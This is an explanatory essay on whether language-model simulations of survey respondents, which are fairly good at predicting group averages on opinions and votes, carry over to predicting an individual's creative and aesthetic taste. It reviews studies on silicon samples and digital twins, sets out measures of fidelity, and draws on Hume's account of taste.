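# Does success at simulating opinion surveys carry over to simulating creative and aesthetic taste?

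## What is simulated, and what counts as getting a person's taste right

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and uses this to continue text. Researchers in political science, psychology and marketing use such models to simulate survey respondents. They give the model a description of a person, ask it a question, and record the reply as the answer such a person would give. The best-known results concern votes and political attitudes. Far fewer studies have tested whether the method also works for taste, meaning what a person finds funny, moving, beautiful or well written.

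Suppose a model receives descriptions of the voters in one county, and its answers add up to nearly the county's official vote shares. Does that result give a studio any reason to believe the model's prediction about whether a particular reader will enjoy a story it wants to sell?

Both kinds of prediction have been tried on real elections and films. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election that named the right winner in 47 of 51 contests (the fifty states and the District of Columbia) and missed the Democratic share of the vote by 6.52 percentage points on average. *United in Diversity*, which used background information on 26,000 eligible European voters, found that predictions of the 2024 European Parliament elections largely failed. For films, iScreeningRoom (2026), a company that runs test screenings, announced a tool that processes an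 unreleased film and predicts its audience score. The company claims that its predictions for eight films kept out of training were, on average, within about a quarter of a point of the scores its real audiences gave. This is the vendor's own figure for very few films, and even if it is accurate, it measures how well the tool predicts an audience's average score, not which viewers liked the film.

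### How a persona prompt works

The description of the person is called the persona. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "silicon sample" and worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They started with records of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. A template turned each recorded fact, such as race, gender, age, party, ideology or churchgoing, into a short first-person statement, and the statements together made up a backstory. If a fact was missing from a participant's record, the template left out the corresponding statement.

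The backstory ended in an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each possible next word. They combined the probabilities of words that pointed to the same candidate (for Trump these included "donald" and "republican") and counted the persona as a Trump voter if his probability was above one half. They used the same model for every participant and changed only the prompt.

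Newer models follow instructions, so the prompt no longer has to end in mid-sentence. The prompt in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) starts with a profile of the person or their past survey answers, followed by the new questions, an instruction to respond as that persona, and a format for the reply. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compares a thin persona, which contains only demographic answers, with a thick one. The thick persona adds the participant's answers and choices on questions about the product category and the brand, along with scales that measure individual differences. The model is instructed to use all this "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

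A silicon sample is a set of answers from a series of personas, and it stands in for a population. Argyle and colleagues give the logic as a weighted sum. With V for the vote and B for the backstory, it looks like this in simplified form:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories B

The model supplies P(V | B), the way people with a given backstory vote. The survey supplies P(B), how common each backstory is, because people who write on the internet are not representative of the electorate. The estimated vote total is correct if the model has the right proportions for each backstory, and the degree to which it reproduces such patterns is its algorithmic fidelity. Argyle and colleagues add that this does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual. If 60 percent of the people who share a backstory vote Republican, the correct probability is 0.6 for all of them, which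 doesn't show how any one of them votes.

The members of a silicon sample need not represent actual people. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) drew its voters from more than 330,000 personas that a computer had generated from census totals and commercial data, and compared their votes with the real results. Because no persona was modelled on a particular person, nobody could check whether an individual persona's answers were accurate.

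*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a simulation built from one individual's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that person would. One set of twins it describes used two-hour interviews, about 6,500 words per person. The paper calls every twin a lossy representation because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

A synthetic respondent built from a real person's record may not answer as that person does. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the synthetic answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people who share the profile, but only 0.28 with the actual participant's answers.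 A studio asking about one reader needs the second kind of agreement.

### Three levels of success

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) define terms that distinguish these cases. An item is something people respond to, such as a survey question, a song or a story. The item mean is the average human response to it, and a person's deviation is how far their response is from that mean. A simulation has item-mean fidelity if its average prediction for an item matches the human average. It has distributional fidelity if its predictions also spread around that average as the human answers do. It has individual fidelity if, in addition, each person's predicted deviation matches their real one.

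Take four readers who rate one story from 1 to 10, and three sets of predictions for them. The numbers are invented.

| | Real rating | Same guess for everyone | Shuffled | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Reader B | 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Reader C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Reader D | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average error | – | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The shuffled column contains the real ratings, but assigned to the wrong readers. Its mean and spread are correct, so a studio could use it to learn how sharply the story divides its audience. It is useless for predicting any one reader's rating, because the correlation between the shuffled predictions and the real ratings is zero.

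Guessing 5 for everyone gets only the mean right, yet its average error is smaller than the shuffled column's. Guesses near the middle tend to have a lower average error, whether or not they contain any information about the person. This matters because published studies often report accuracy as average error.

The cautious column gets the spread wrong, and it also fails the strict definition of individual fidelity because no predicted deviation is the right size. But every predicted deviation is in the right direction, and a studio could use the column to decide whom to send the story to. For that decision, ranking the readers correctly matters more than matching the spread, so a simulation can be useful for predicting individuals even if it describes the whole audience poorly.

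Predicting vote shares tests much less than this. With two candidates, the share determines the whole distribution, so a model that correctly predicts a county's 60 to 40 split has also predicted the spread. An average rating of 5.5 could come from an audience that gave only fives and sixes or from one split between ones and tens. Vote shares also don't test predictions about individuals, which the studio needs, because the total stays the same if two voters swap ballots.

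Predicting the winner of an election is an even weaker achievement, because a simulation can do it while exaggerating how uniformly groups vote. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) predicted the winner correctly in eight of nine states in the 2024 election with one of its types of persona. In California, one of those nine states, 98.2 percent of the personas voted Democratic and none voted for Trump. Across the sample, every Black persona chose Harris, compared with 83 percent of real Black voters.

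Most published work checks only the lowest level. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply such simulated answers and found that 35 checked only item means, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well predicting the item mean for everybody would do, which is the "same guess" column above.

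### Four things called taste

Researchers use "taste" for at least four different measurements, and a model could do well at one and badly at the rest.

Questions about how much someone likes a genre, such as jazz or detective novels, are the taste questions closest to an opinion survey. People answer them from memory and self-image, without a particular work in front of them. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume observed that all who speak a language praise elegance and spirit in writing and condemn coldness and affectation, but that this agreement vanishes when critics discuss particular works. Two readers can both truthfully say they love dry wit, yet never laugh at the same page. Hume thought the reverse tends to happen with matters of opinion, where people who explain their terms often discover that they agreed all along. His observation is not a measurement, but it is a good reason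 not to count success at simulating answers about genres as success at simulating responses to particular works.

To rate a particular work, a person must have read, heard or seen it. The rating reflects both the work and how the person uses the scale, since two readers who enjoyed a book equally may give it a seven and a nine.

Asking people to choose between two works removes differences in how generously they rate, because everyone has to pick one. It is also more like what customers do in a shop. But a choice doesn't show how much the reader liked either work, and they may have disliked both. Random guessing would get half of these choices right, so 55 percent accuracy is only five percentage points better than chance.

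Judging quality differs from reporting enjoyment, since people can admire a novel without enjoying it or enjoy one they would never defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains why the two should be kept apart. If calling a piece of music beautiful meant only that the speaker had felt a certain pleasure, it would tell us nothing about the music's capacity to please anyone else. Unlike "I liked it", a judgment of quality implies that other people should agree.

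### What a prediction has to match

A vote is an act separate from the respondent's report of it, so the report can be wrong. Officials count the ballots, and anyone can look up the returns. But ballots are secret, so a study of individual voters has to rely on what people told a survey, as Argyle and colleagues did. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which simulates Czech elections, allows either official results or self-reported votes as its ground truth, the standard against which it scores a prediction. The two can disagree, since people misremember and misreport how they voted.

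An answer about voting can be checked against what the person does, but many opinion survey questions, such as how far someone trusts politicians, can't be checked this way. Suchecki and Florès therefore treat a participant's answer as one noisy observation of an attitude, and say that pairing it with a synthetic answer does not make it ground truth. In this respect, attitude questions are more like questions of taste than questions about votes.

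The ground truth for a genre is what the person says about it on the day they are asked. For a particular work, it is the rating they give after experiencing it. For a choice between two works, it is the work they pick, which is an action, though one the researcher staged. In all three cases, people may distort their answers, for example by claiming to love a classic out of embarrassment, and there is no public count to check them against.

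One might hope for a firmer standard when judging quality, and Hume's essay is the classic attempt to supply one. Hume argues that some judges are better than others. He is qualifying the view that "all sentiment is right" because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, whereas only one of a thousand opinions on a matter of fact is true. Nobody really believes this view, he points out, since ranking the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He illustrates how judges differ with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one detects a trace of leather, the other a trace of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Good critics have this delicacy, together with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Their joint verdict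 is Hume's standard of taste, and in his view who these critics are is a question of fact, open to argument and evidence.

Anyone who accepts this has a ground truth for quality beyond the person's own response, and could fairly test a model as a critic by scoring it against a panel of such critics. Simulating a person is a different task, because a reader may put the studio's story down after ten pages even if it is excellent. In Hume's example, a model that answers "Milton" for a reader who prefers Ogilby has simulated that reader wrongly, even though Milton is the better poet. The error is easy to overlook because the answer looks sensible. Even when the question is about quality, a model answering as this reader has to give the verdict the reader would give, mistaken or not.

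Hume also accepts that some differences in taste, which come from temperament or from age and country, are blameless on both sides. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person likes tenderness where another likes raillery. Hume says no standard can decide between such preferences. Most of what a studio wants to know about a reader is probably a preference of this kind, for which even someone who believes in good critics can appeal only to the reader.

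The example of Ovid and Tacitus also implies that a simulation must target a person's taste at a particular time. Hume remarks that a first reading comes with a flutter of thought that confuses the genuine feeling, and that a poor moment or a distracted mood can spoil a response. A rating therefore reflects both the story and the reader's state when reading it. Researchers separate the two with a retest, in which the same people respond to the same items again some time later. A simulation could hope to predict only the part of a response that repeats. If the studio asks its reader only once, it cannot tell whether a wrong prediction came from the model's error or the reader's state that day.

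## What opinion-survey simulations have shown

### GPT-3 and three American elections

In the 2022 study that made silicon samples famous, Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3 and proposed four criteria that a model should meet before researchers use it in place of human respondents. First, readers should be unable to tell its answers from human ones. Second, they should be able to infer from an answer what kind of person the backstory given to the model described. Third, the answer should follow naturally from that backstory in form, tone and content. Fourth, the answers taken together should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior that appear in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for these criteria and asked instead for repeated support across different surveys, measures and groups.

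The researchers began with an earlier survey that had asked Americans to describe Democrats and Republicans in four words each. They wrote a backstory for each participant, had GPT-3 produce its own lists from the backstories, and hired 2,873 people to judge a mixture of 7,675 human and GPT-3 lists. The judges thought a human had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, where random guessing would get 33 percent. GPT-3's lists passed as human about as often as the real ones did, but carried somewhat less information about their supposed writers.

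The votes gave a harder test, because the researchers could set each persona beside the survey participant behind it.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Same vote, all participants | Same vote, strong partisans | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 | 89% | 97% | 53% |

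GPT-3's simulated vote share for Mitt Romney in 2012 was off by 1.3 points. Its share for Donald Trump in 2020 was off by six points, in an election held after the model's training text ended.

Argyle and colleagues did not claim success at simulating individuals, although agreement of 85 to 89 percent looks like it. That agreement probably comes mostly from the backstories, which included the participant's party and ideology, since a strong Republican nearly always votes for the Republican. For independents who lean towards neither party, GPT-3 did little better than chance. The researchers point out that such voters are hard for anyone to predict, since they are the most conflicted about the candidates and the least interested in politics. That is fair, but the simulation still worked best for people whose vote could almost be inferred from the prompt.

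In their last test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to eleven survey questions and asked for the twelfth. They measured the association between each pair of answers with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (one answer determines the other). The simulated and human values differed by 0.026 on average. Positive and negative differences partly cancel in that average, but their plot of the individual pairs also showed strong associations where the human data had them and weak ones elsewhere. They did not check in this test whether GPT-3 predicted individual participants' answers correctly.

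In an early critique, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. The models favored whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orderings of the options, the answers moved towards an even split, and on average they were no closer to the census figures than to that even split. The result shows that the layout of a question can produce what looks like an opinion, but it doesn't refute Argyle and colleagues, because these models had no persona to answer as.

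Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, criticized the use of personas itself. As Wang (2026) summarizes their findings in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, the synthetic answers varied too little, shifted with the prompt's wording, and produced regression coefficients that differed from the human ones. A regression coefficient estimates how much an answer changes with, for example, age or income when other facts stay the same. Political scientists often run surveys to obtain these coefficients, so they have little use for a simulation that gets them wrong, even if its averages are right. Bisbee and colleagues also found that demographic facts added little once the prompt included the person's politics, which fits the pattern in the table above.

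### Interviews with a thousand people

Argyle and colleagues tried to simulate groups, but Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running US survey of attitudes and behavior), a personality questionnaire, several games played for real money, and five social science experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into the model's prompt and instructed it to imitate that person.

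On 177 survey questions, the simulation picked the participant's own answer 68.85 percent of the time, while participants repeated their earlier answer 81.25 percent of the time. The simulation was therefore 85 percent as accurate as the participants, which is the figure people usually quote. Random guessing would have matched 27 percent of the answers. A simulation given only age, gender, race and ideology was 71 percent as accurate as the participants, so the interview added about 14 points.

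A 2026 revision of the paper repeats the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and leaves out 27 questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview. Raw accuracy was 69.4 percent with the interview alone, hardly different from before, and 72.8 percent when the prompt also contained the participant's answers to other survey questions. With demographic facts alone, it was 60.4 percent, about one point higher than from predicting the most common answer for everyone.

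In the revision, Park and colleagues also tested more directly whether the simulations captured the individual, by having the model answer with no information about anyone. The demographic simulations matched this generic respondent 75 percent of the time and the real participant only 61 percent of the time. With the interview and survey answers in the prompt, the simulations matched the generic respondent 64 percent of the time and the participant 73 percent. This is good evidence that a model can predict one person's opinions, but that it needs more than a few demographic facts to do so.

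Some of the gain comes from retrieving answers already in the interview. Participants directly answer about one survey question in ten during the interview, and their other remarks give a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten more. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Relevance matters more than length, and Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting if the task concerned exercise and fitness. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded a company that sells such simulations.

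### Attitudes, personality and money

Results were quite different for different kinds of question, even with the same participants, interviews and model. The table shows figures from the revised paper. Higher is better for the survey, but the figures for personality and the games are average errors, so lower is better.

| | Same guess for everyone | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Participant two weeks later |
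|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, accuracy | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality, error on a 1–5 scale | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games, error on a 0–1 scale | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The personality questionnaire measures five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. The rich data helped about as much with these as with attitudes, closing roughly half the gap between the demographic simulation and the participants' own consistency. The correlations make the simulations look more accurate than the errors do. Even the demographic simulation correlated 0.73 with the participants' trait scores, though its average error was no smaller than if it had made the same guess for everybody.

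In the games, participants decided what to do with money, such as how much of a sum to share with another person in the dictator game. Their choices were fairly consistent, so they should have been predictable, but no simulation predicted them meaningfully better than the sample average did. Adding the interview and survey answers lowered the correlation with participants' choices slightly, from about 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.50. The simulated players tended to choose whatever earned the most money, and a longer description of the person did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview captures how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how this turns into behavior when there are incentives.

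Accuracy therefore varied by task even within a single study. A two-hour life-history interview helped predict what people would say about themselves and society, but not what they would do in a short task involving money. The study doesn't show whether such an interview would help predict how much someone enjoys a story, which is neither a survey attitude nor a financial decision.

### What newer models get right and wrong

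In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-3, still had the problems that Bisbee and colleagues described. They gave the model 14 demographic facts about each of 2,012 participants in the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, then had it answer 27 questions as each participant, 30 times over. Eight questions were about the effects of immigration, and 19 were about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are ever justifiable. The researchers ran the whole test first with each question in a separate prompt and then with all the questions in one prompt, which was cheaper and no less accurate.

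The simulated averages missed the human ones by about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of people's answers from their average), which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. Some individual errors are large. On whether immigration gives asylum to political refugees, real Singaporeans averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), while simulated ones averaged 1.76 with separate prompts and 1.30 with a single prompt. Simulated respondents gave exactly the same answer as the participant they represented on only about 40 percent of questions.

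The lack of disagreement among simulated respondents is more striking. Asked whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits one isn't entitled to, real people averaged 2.51 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The simulated average was 1.00, which is possible only if practically every simulated respondent said "never". By their own counts, Lam and colleagues had to drop seven of the 27 questions from their analysis of associations because at least one set of simulated answers had no variation.

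They also examined which opinions go together. They mapped the human answers, placing two answers close together when the same people tended to give both, and made a second map for the simulated answers. The two maps bore little resemblance to each other. A simulation can get every average right and still combine opinions in ways that no population does. Sociologists use maps like these to study culture because what an opinion means often depends on the other opinions held with it.

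Park and colleagues measured the same faults in their revised paper. With demographic personas, the spread of simulated answers was 70 percent of the human spread. The average correlation between pairs of opinions was 0.36, three times the human value of 0.12, so the simulated people were far too consistent. Adding interviews and survey answers raised the spread to 87 percent and lowered the average correlation to 0.21. The richer data therefore removed roughly half the distortion, but collecting them required interviewing everyone first.

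Suchecki and Florès offer an explanation, based on their 14,000 matched Europeans. The facts in the persona accounted for 19 percent of the variation in real people's answers. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, the persona produced variation equal to 62 percent of all the variation among humans. Gemini also kept closer to the typical answer for each profile, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.44 for real participants. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Asking the model the same question several times did not restore the missing individual differences, because the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained.

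Over-determination would explain why a model can simulate averages well but not individuals. In an average over many people with the same profile, their differences from the typical answer largely cancel out, so a model that ignores those differences can still estimate the average well.

Simulations can also get the order of several effects right but their sizes wrong. Park and colleagues simulated five experiments, each measuring an effect as the difference between two groups' averages. The simulated effects correlated 0.92 with the real ones, but even with the richest personas they were typically about five times too large. A researcher who used the simulated effects to decide how many participants to recruit would recruit far too few.

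### What the name of a country adds

If the personal details in a persona have so little effect, something else must produce the agreement between simulated and real averages. Wang looked for it in the European Social Survey, using 42 questions, 30 countries and 685 respondents from each country. For each question, Wang asked a model to answer as each respondent, averaged the answers by country, and correlated the 30 simulated averages with the 30 real ones.

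When the personas contained only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation across questions was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone also gave 0.52. A full profile of twenty facts did slightly worse, at 0.44. The model produced the answers of a generic Finn or Bulgarian, and adding details about individuals did not improve the country averages.

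Wang also estimated each country's result by averaging the survey results of neighboring countries, which requires no language model. This ranked the countries about as well as the model did (0.55 versus 0.52), and its typical error in estimating a country's actual level was less than a third of the model's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the neighbors' averages come from the very survey that a silicon sample is supposed to replace. But a researcher who has last year's results from neighboring countries should probably use those instead.

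On 11 of the 42 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. The worst correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On nearly all 11, a higher number meant less agreement, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers. When Wang named the two ends of the scale in words, the reversals mostly disappeared. The model had apparently matched attitudes to countries correctly but reversed the scale. A published failure may therefore result from the prompt's formatting, and the same could happen in any test of taste that asks for ratings from 1 to 5.

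Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real individuals never exceeded 0.03, whereas an ordinary statistical model with five demographic facts reached 0.21. Wang's two models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters. The correlation of 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found with Gemini suggests that larger models do better. The more lasting result may be that success with averages did not predict success with individuals. Switzerland had one of the best matches between simulated and real averages (0.91) but a correlation of only 0.014 for individuals. Israel had the highest individual correlation, 0.077, although its averages matched less well (0.75).

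### From opinions to products

Market researchers have applied the method to a question closer to taste, whether people would buy a product. Maier and colleagues (2025) simulated answers to this question for new personal-care products, in work by the consultancy PyMC Labs with the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive. According to Suchecki and Florès, the model writes a free-text reaction to the product instead of picking a number. A program then compares the meaning of that text with reference statements for the points on the rating scale, and the closest statements determine the rating. This avoids some of the problems with asking the model for a number directly, and the simulated ratings had a realistic spread.

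The comparison covered 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses. The simulation reproduced the product ranking at about 90 percent of the reliability that human respondents reach when the survey is repeated.

The 90 percent reported by Maier and colleagues and the 85 percent reported by Park and colleagues measure different things. Park and colleagues compared each participant's answers with the simulation of that participant, while Maier and colleagues compared averages for each product, taken over about 160 people. A simulation could reach 90 percent by working out that most people want a toothpaste that whitens teeth, without knowing which customers care about it. That may be all a company needs to decide which of several products to develop, and it would also be useful to a publisher choosing between two covers. But the agreement is on average purchase intentions, not actual purchases.

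### How far the results hold for opinions

Under favorable conditions, a model can come close to a group's whole distribution of answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the simulated and real distributions to match. Across 400 test cases from opinion surveys, it reports an error of about 6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which had a few examples in its prompt, and the same for a much smaller model trained on survey results. On a separate set of questions held out from its training, the smaller model's error was 4.5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for simply using the national figure for every group. Most of the accuracy came from knowing what the country as a whole thinks, and accounting for differences between groups reduced the error by only about one percentage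 point.

Simulations also do better on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report a simulation that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight, which published the study, surveys real people and so has an interest in the outcome. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if the models had partly absorbed published polls. This suggests that simulations may do poorly on a story nobody has read yet, because there are no polls about it to absorb.

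The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, has experimented with simulated respondents but does not use them in its reporting. According to its summary of the research, AI-generated estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree.

Simulating average opinions is reasonably well supported when the question is familiar, the options are clear, and a researcher can check a few of the results against real data. The evidence for simulating individuals is narrower. It comes largely from one sample of Americans who had first talked about themselves for two hours, and it supports simulating what they said about their attitudes and character but shows no comparable gain for what they did with money.

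## Separating knowledge of the question from knowledge of the person

One study of a set of digital twins reported that they were nearly as accurate as the people they represented, but another study of the same twins reported that their answers hardly distinguished one person from another. The two studies scored the twins differently. A reanalysis of both shows how much of a simulation's success comes from information about the question and how much from information about the person.

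### One set of twins, two conclusions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected the data behind the twins. In four surveys in early 2025, 2,058 Americans each spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions, including 279 from personality tests and 85 that tested reasoning and knowledge. The fourth survey repeated 88 earlier questions. Of these, 48 came from well-known experiments on errors of judgment, and 40 asked whether the participant would buy a product at a given price. A model received each participant's other answers and predicted their answers to these 88 questions.

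For a yes-or-no question, a prediction was either right or wrong. For other questions, accuracy was 100 percent minus the distance between the prediction and the real answer, as a percentage of the scale's range. Predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83 percent accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that the twins were about 72 percent accurate, which is 88 percent of participants' accuracy in reproducing their own answers.

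Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, known together as the Megastudy. These measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. Twins given a participant's full record, which contained hundreds of answers, were 74.8 percent accurate, only 1.4 points better than the 73.4 percent achieved with no information about the person. Twins given only 14 demographic facts were 74.6 percent accurate, and random answers scored 62.9 percent.

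Peng and colleagues also correlated the twins' answers with the participants' for each outcome. The average correlation was 0.197 with the full record, 0.145 with demographic facts and 0.080 with no personal information. The last figure is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. The full record helped tell people apart, but only slightly. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 is enough to pick the higher scorer of two random people about 56 percent of the time.

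Accuracy and correlation can diverge because a simulation may rank people well and still place all of them too high. On one outcome, participants' sense of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 89.2 to 90.7 percent.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed both studies by splitting each answer three times. Suppose three people rate a story, a song and a joke from 1 to 10, then again a month later. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the first rating, then the second.

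| | Story | Song | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 8 | 5, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Ben | 4, 6 | 8, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Carl | 4, 4 | 2, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Item mean, both times | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The first split is between the item mean and the person's deviation from it. Anna's first rating of the story is the item mean of 6 plus her deviation of 4. Someone who knew nothing about Anna could predict the 6.

The second split divides the deviation into stable signal, which repeats, and noise, which doesn't. Anna's deviation on the story was +4 the first time and +2 the second, so her stable signal is +3, and the noise was +1 and then −1.

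The third split divides the stable signal into a person signal and a person-by-item signal. Anna's stable signal is +3 for the story and 0 for both the song and the joke, so her person signal is the average, +1, which means she rates things one point higher than other people do on average. The rest is her person-by-item signal, which is +2 for the story and −1 for each of the others. This table shows the same calculation for all three people.

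| | Person signal | Story | Song | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Carl | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Carl is a harsh rater who likes the joke. A model that had learned only his harshness would predict that he rates the joke 3, one point below the item mean, but his ratings of it average 5. The last three columns contain most of what we usually call a person's taste.

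The noise in this example cancels out exactly, which wouldn't happen with real data. Ahn and colleagues therefore estimate how much each part contributes to the variance of the deviations (their average squared size) across all people and items, rather than calculating these signals person by person.

To score a model on deviations alone, they use a measure called de-meaned R². Let z be a person's answer to an item, ẑ the model's prediction of it, and m the item mean. Then

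d = z − m and d̂ = ẑ − m

de-meaned R² = [correlation of d with d̂]², over all pairs of a person and an item

Suppose a model predicts 7, 5 and 4 for Anna's ratings of the story, song and joke, 6, 6 and 4 for Ben's, and 5, 4 and 4 for Carl's. Only four of the nine predictions differ from the item mean, each by one point. The predicted deviations correlate 0.87 with the deviations in the first set of ratings, so the de-meaned R² is 0.75. A model can therefore score well even if its predictions stay close to the item means, as long as they deviate in the right direction. A model that predicts the item mean for everybody gets no credit, because every d̂ is then zero.

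Squaring a weak correlation makes it look weaker. A de-meaned R² of 4 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, which is small but may still be useful for some purposes.

### Results from four datasets

Ahn and colleagues scored predictions for four datasets: Twin-2K-500, the Megastudy, the American election survey that Argyle and colleagues had simulated with GPT-3, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. For SocSci210, they used a model already trained on 170 of the experiments and tested it on the other 40.

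Each model was compared with an item-mean baseline, which predicts a participant's answer by averaging the other participants' answers to the same question. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 100, but its definition varies by row, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
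| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The baseline, which ignores who the person is, was more accurate than the model in all four cases. This explains the favorable conclusion about Twin-2K-500. By the same scoring method, the model reached 89.0 percent of the participants' own consistency, and the baseline reached 92.6 percent.

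The baseline is a fair comparison for judging how strongly a score of 89 percent of human consistency supports a claim of individual simulation. It does have an advantage, because it uses human answers to the very question being asked. A researcher who had those answers would not need a simulation, so the baseline should not be treated as a rival product.

The model may have learned something from the persona and still lost to the baseline because it misjudged the item means. In the Megastudy, its averages differed from the human averages by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. De-meaned R² is a more direct test of whether the persona helped, although errors in the item means can lower it too. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the model's own averages, rather than the human averages, from its predictions, the Megastudy R² rose from 4.44 to 5.70 percent.

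The small association is real. De-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036 percent in 10,000 runs in which each participant's predictions were reassigned to someone else in the same study.

The election survey's higher figure comes almost entirely from two of its four questions. GPT-3's predictions explained 21.42 percent of the differences between people on ideology and 18.75 percent on party identification, but only 0.05 percent on patriotism. Party and ideology are closely correlated in the United States, and GPT-3 had the participant's answers to the other questions when it predicted each one.

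A simulation can beat this kind of baseline. Park and colleagues' interview-based twins did so on attitude questions, but those twins had much more material relevant to the questions.

Some studies instead report a correlation across questions for each participant, which is usually much higher. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several other models on Twin-2K-500. Correlations across people for a single question were mostly below 0.30, while correlations across questions for a single person were medium to large. A model can score well on the second measure by predicting which questions get high answers from everybody. In the Megastudy, Ahn and colleagues found that a participant's answers correlated 0.350 on average with the twin's answers and 0.415 with other participants' average answers.

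### How much there was to predict

A low score could mean that people's deviations from the item means are mostly noise, in which case no model could do better. We can check this with the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, which participants answered twice, about four weeks apart. Their deviations on the two occasions correlated at 0.612. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the stable signal is all they have in common, so 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations is stable and 38.8 percent is noise.

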